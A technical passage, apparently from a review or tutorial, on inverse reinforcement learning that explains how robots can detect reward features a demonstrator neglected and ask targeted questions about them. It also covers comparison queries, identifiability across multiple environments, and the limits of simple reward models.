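These methods need to know which weights are in doubt. When the demonstrator wasn't paying attention, the usual standard error can be misleadingly small. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues look for neglected features as follows:

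1. Measure how much each feature's total varies across the demonstrations.
2. Simulate demonstrators who attend to different subsets of the features. This gives two reference distributions for each feature, one for its variance when demonstrators attend to it and one for when they ignore it.
3. For every subset of features, calculate how well the observed variances fit the assumption that the person neglected exactly that subset. Choose the most probable subset.
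4. Tell the person which features the robot is uncertain about, and request new demonstrations that focus on them.
5. Fit one set of weights to all the demonstrations, assuming low attention to the neglected features in the first batch and high attention to them in the second. For the other features, assume the reverse.

The reference distributions are needed because a variance means little by itself. Distance to a laptop may vary more than the tilt of a cup even when the person controls both carefully.

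In the simulated test, a robot arm carried coffee, with four features: distance to a laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and the cup's tilt. The learner received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more that targeted particular features. Targeting the features that the method identified recovered the reward faster than targeting random ones, and worked almost as well as knowing the neglected features in advance. Height was the exception, as mentioned earlier, because new demonstrations had little to fix there.

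Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Each gave demonstrations three times, once without guidance, once after watching the robot try the task, and once after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. The table gives the average change in normalized reward, where 1 is the full range of true reward among the test movements.

| Before the new demonstrations | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
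| Watching the robot | −0.016 |
| Explanation naming the feature | +0.021 |

The differences between the explanation and the other two conditions are statistically significant, but the gain is only about 2 percent of the range. The gain also depended on the attention levels in step 5. When the learner gave all demonstrations the same attention levels, reward fell by 0.017 even with the explanation. When it used the special levels in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from how the learner interpreted the demonstrations. The explanation justifies that interpretation because it specifies what the person should focus on.

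The study doesn't test the detection method, since the explanation always named the correct feature. The explanation's wording was also a problem. When participants were told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance, while others kept as far away as possible.

### Does high variance mean neglect or information?

Merker and colleagues treat high variance as a sign of neglect. But a weight's standard error is T/(σ√n), so high variance makes the weight easier to estimate. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) takes this statistical view, in which greater curvature means fewer demonstrations are needed.

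The two views are compatible because they concern different quantities. Suppose the operator repeatedly chooses between two routes that are identical except for one near pass. An operator who ignores people takes the near pass half the time, which gives a spread of 0.5. At T = 1, 100 choices determine the product of attention and weight to within about 0.2, as the statistical view predicts. This product is close to zero. An attentive operator with a weight of −5 would produce a spread of only 0.08, so the reference distributions rule out that case. We can only learn whether the operator doesn't mind near passes or wasn't watching for them by asking.

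The variance test has the opposite weakness. Near passes don't vary among A, B and C. If the reference simulations use the same empty aisles, attentive and inattentive demonstrators both have zero variance, so the test can't distinguish them. If the simulations include busy aisles, zero variance looks like careful avoidance. A designer therefore needs to check the standard errors too.

### Comparisons instead of more demonstrations

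People who struggled to demonstrate a feature may struggle again. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up published in October, replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The method keeps what the first demonstrations revealed about well-demonstrated features and assumes that irrelevant features have weights close to zero. It discards what the demonstrations seemed to reveal about neglected features and gives the weight of each one a *flat prior*, which favors no value over any other.

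In the earlier example of the inattentive operator, the demonstrations gave a near-pass weight of 0 with a standard error of 0.1. If the learner uses this estimate as its prior and holds the other weights fixed, each answer preferring B to F lowers the estimate by only about 0.09, and the robot needs about 16 such answers before it stops choosing F. With a flat prior between −10 and 0, one such answer moves the average weight to about −6, and the robot picks D. A learner that trusts the original estimate may also see little reason to ask about near passes.

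In 20 simulated cases with one or two neglected features, the flat prior improved normalized reward over standard question selection by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 percent after four questions, came in a task where the robot carried a sharp utensil and the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person.

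If the method wrongly classifies a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discards good information, and the robot does worse until new answers replace that information.

Twelve people answered ten comparisons for each of two neglected features, with and without the flat prior and with and without an explanation naming the feature. The flat prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants did not significantly prefer them. As in the earlier study, Merker and colleagues supplied the correct diagnosis, so the results measure the benefit of asking about the right feature but not how often the robot would identify that feature.

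Comparisons required much less physical effort than guiding the arm did in the earlier study, with average ratings of 3.8 and 31.7. Overall workload was also lower, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Demonstrations have the advantage that each one implicitly rejects many alternatives. Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed the possible weights more than comparisons did with a budget of five pieces of feedback, but less when feedback was unlimited.

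Explanations can also hide the trade-off the question was meant to reveal. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as more questions were asked. The simulated people considered only the named feature, so their answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. One human participant was unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. An operator who looks only at near passes will prefer B to F whether the weight is −0.5 or −50. If the learner treats this as an ordinary comparison, it will wrongly conclude that the weight is below −2.2. For the parcel robot, it would be better to mention near passes and then ask the operator to weigh them against parcels and energy.

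### Several environments or several demonstrators

Demonstrations from another environment can also supply the missing information. A change in the weights stays undetermined only if it has no effect on behavior in any of the environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into an exact test. The test assumes that the demonstrators share one reward, that each is soft-optimal in its own environment, and that the temperature is known.

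In environment i, a change Δw in the weights has no effect on behavior if there is a number vᵢ(s) for each state such that, for every state s and action a,

Δw·φ(s,a) = vᵢ(s) − γᵢ E[vᵢ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and γᵢ is the discount factor. This is the same cancellation as in the loading-bay example. Two environments determine the weights if no nonzero Δw satisfies the equation in both. If the features can express a constant reward, the weights are determined except for that constant.

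Rolland and colleagues check this by putting the equations for both environments into one matrix. With N states and k linearly independent features, the matrix must have rank 2N + k, or 2N + k − 1 if the features can express a constant. Their model of a company deciding how much to invest has 400 states and three features, and its matrix has the required rank of 803. Without the restriction to three features, the reward would not be identifiable, because the model includes productivity shocks that the company can't influence. Rolland and colleagues prove that with such outside variables, no number of demonstrators can identify an unrestricted reward.

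Even then, the learner may be able to act optimally in a new environment, provided a demonstrator there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid world with random wind, four demonstrators facing different wind patterns were enough to find the best policy for other wind patterns, although the reward remained undetermined.

Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee a good estimate. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where two environments pass, yet both demonstrators are nearly optimal under the negative of the true reward. A learner that accepts this reversed reward does badly in a third environment. The curvature shows how close two environments are to failing the test.

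Villin and colleagues use curvature to choose where to request the next demonstration. They add up the curvature from all demonstrations so far and pick the environment that would add the most in directions where the total is small. In 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations chosen this way did as well as 100 collected by cycling through the mazes. The method often chose mazes with no reachable goal. A demonstrator who wanders randomly in such a maze reveals that all the reachable cells have the same reward.

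Their guarantee for a new environment has two error terms. The first shrinks roughly as one over the number of demonstrations. The second comes from directions that none of the available environments covers, so more demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it. For example, if every available warehouse has empty aisles, choosing carefully among them won't help infer how much near passes matter.

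Demonstrations in a warehouse with busy aisles would help most in estimating the near-pass weight if near passes came with a benefit. When the two routes were otherwise identical and the operator's true weight was −5, the standard error of the estimate was about 1.2 after 100 choices. If the busy route also delivers five more parcels, the operator takes it half the time and the standard error falls to 0.2. But those 100 choices include about 50 near passes, so the designer should collect such demonstrations in a simulator or use comparisons.

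### What questions cannot supply

An operator who has driven only in empty aisles may not know how to weigh parcels against near passes. Saying whether avoiding a near pass is worth more or less than three parcels is easier than giving an exact number, and the comparison is enough for the parcel robot. The designer can check the answer by asking about the same trade-off in another way. Suppose the operator prefers D to E but would accept one near pass for two parcels. With an energy weight of −2, the first answer implies a near-pass weight below −3 and the second implies one above −2. These conflict, so either the operator is unsure or a linear reward doesn't describe the preference, perhaps because the first near pass matters less than the ninth. The robot should then keep to D, the cautious choice.

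Asking better questions can't make up for a reward model that is too simple. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), choosing questions carefully instead of randomly cut the number needed to reach 10 percent error from 958 to 413. A linear reward model never reached 10 percent error even with carefully chosen questions, while a more flexible model kept improving.

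The learner can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list, and the missing feature can distort the answers to other questions. If F shakes fragile goods and the learner doesn't record this, an operator who rejects F because of the shaking will seem to object to near passes. Made-up outcomes avoid this confusion because they mention only the listed features, but they give the operator no reason to bring up fragile goods. The designer may discover what is missing by showing the operator real or simulated routes and asking why they rejected one.

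Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have language models draft the feature list by playing a stakeholder and a facilitator who discuss what people might care about. Merker and colleagues use a language model to remove features that seem irrelevant. If the model removes a feature that matters, the learner pushes that feature's weight toward zero and doesn't direct questions at it.

A listed feature can also measure the wrong thing. In a kitchen test by Merker and colleagues, the stove feature was the distance from the robot's gripper to the center of the cooktop. The gripper could pass close to the stove's edge and still register as far away, and no weight on that feature can correct that.
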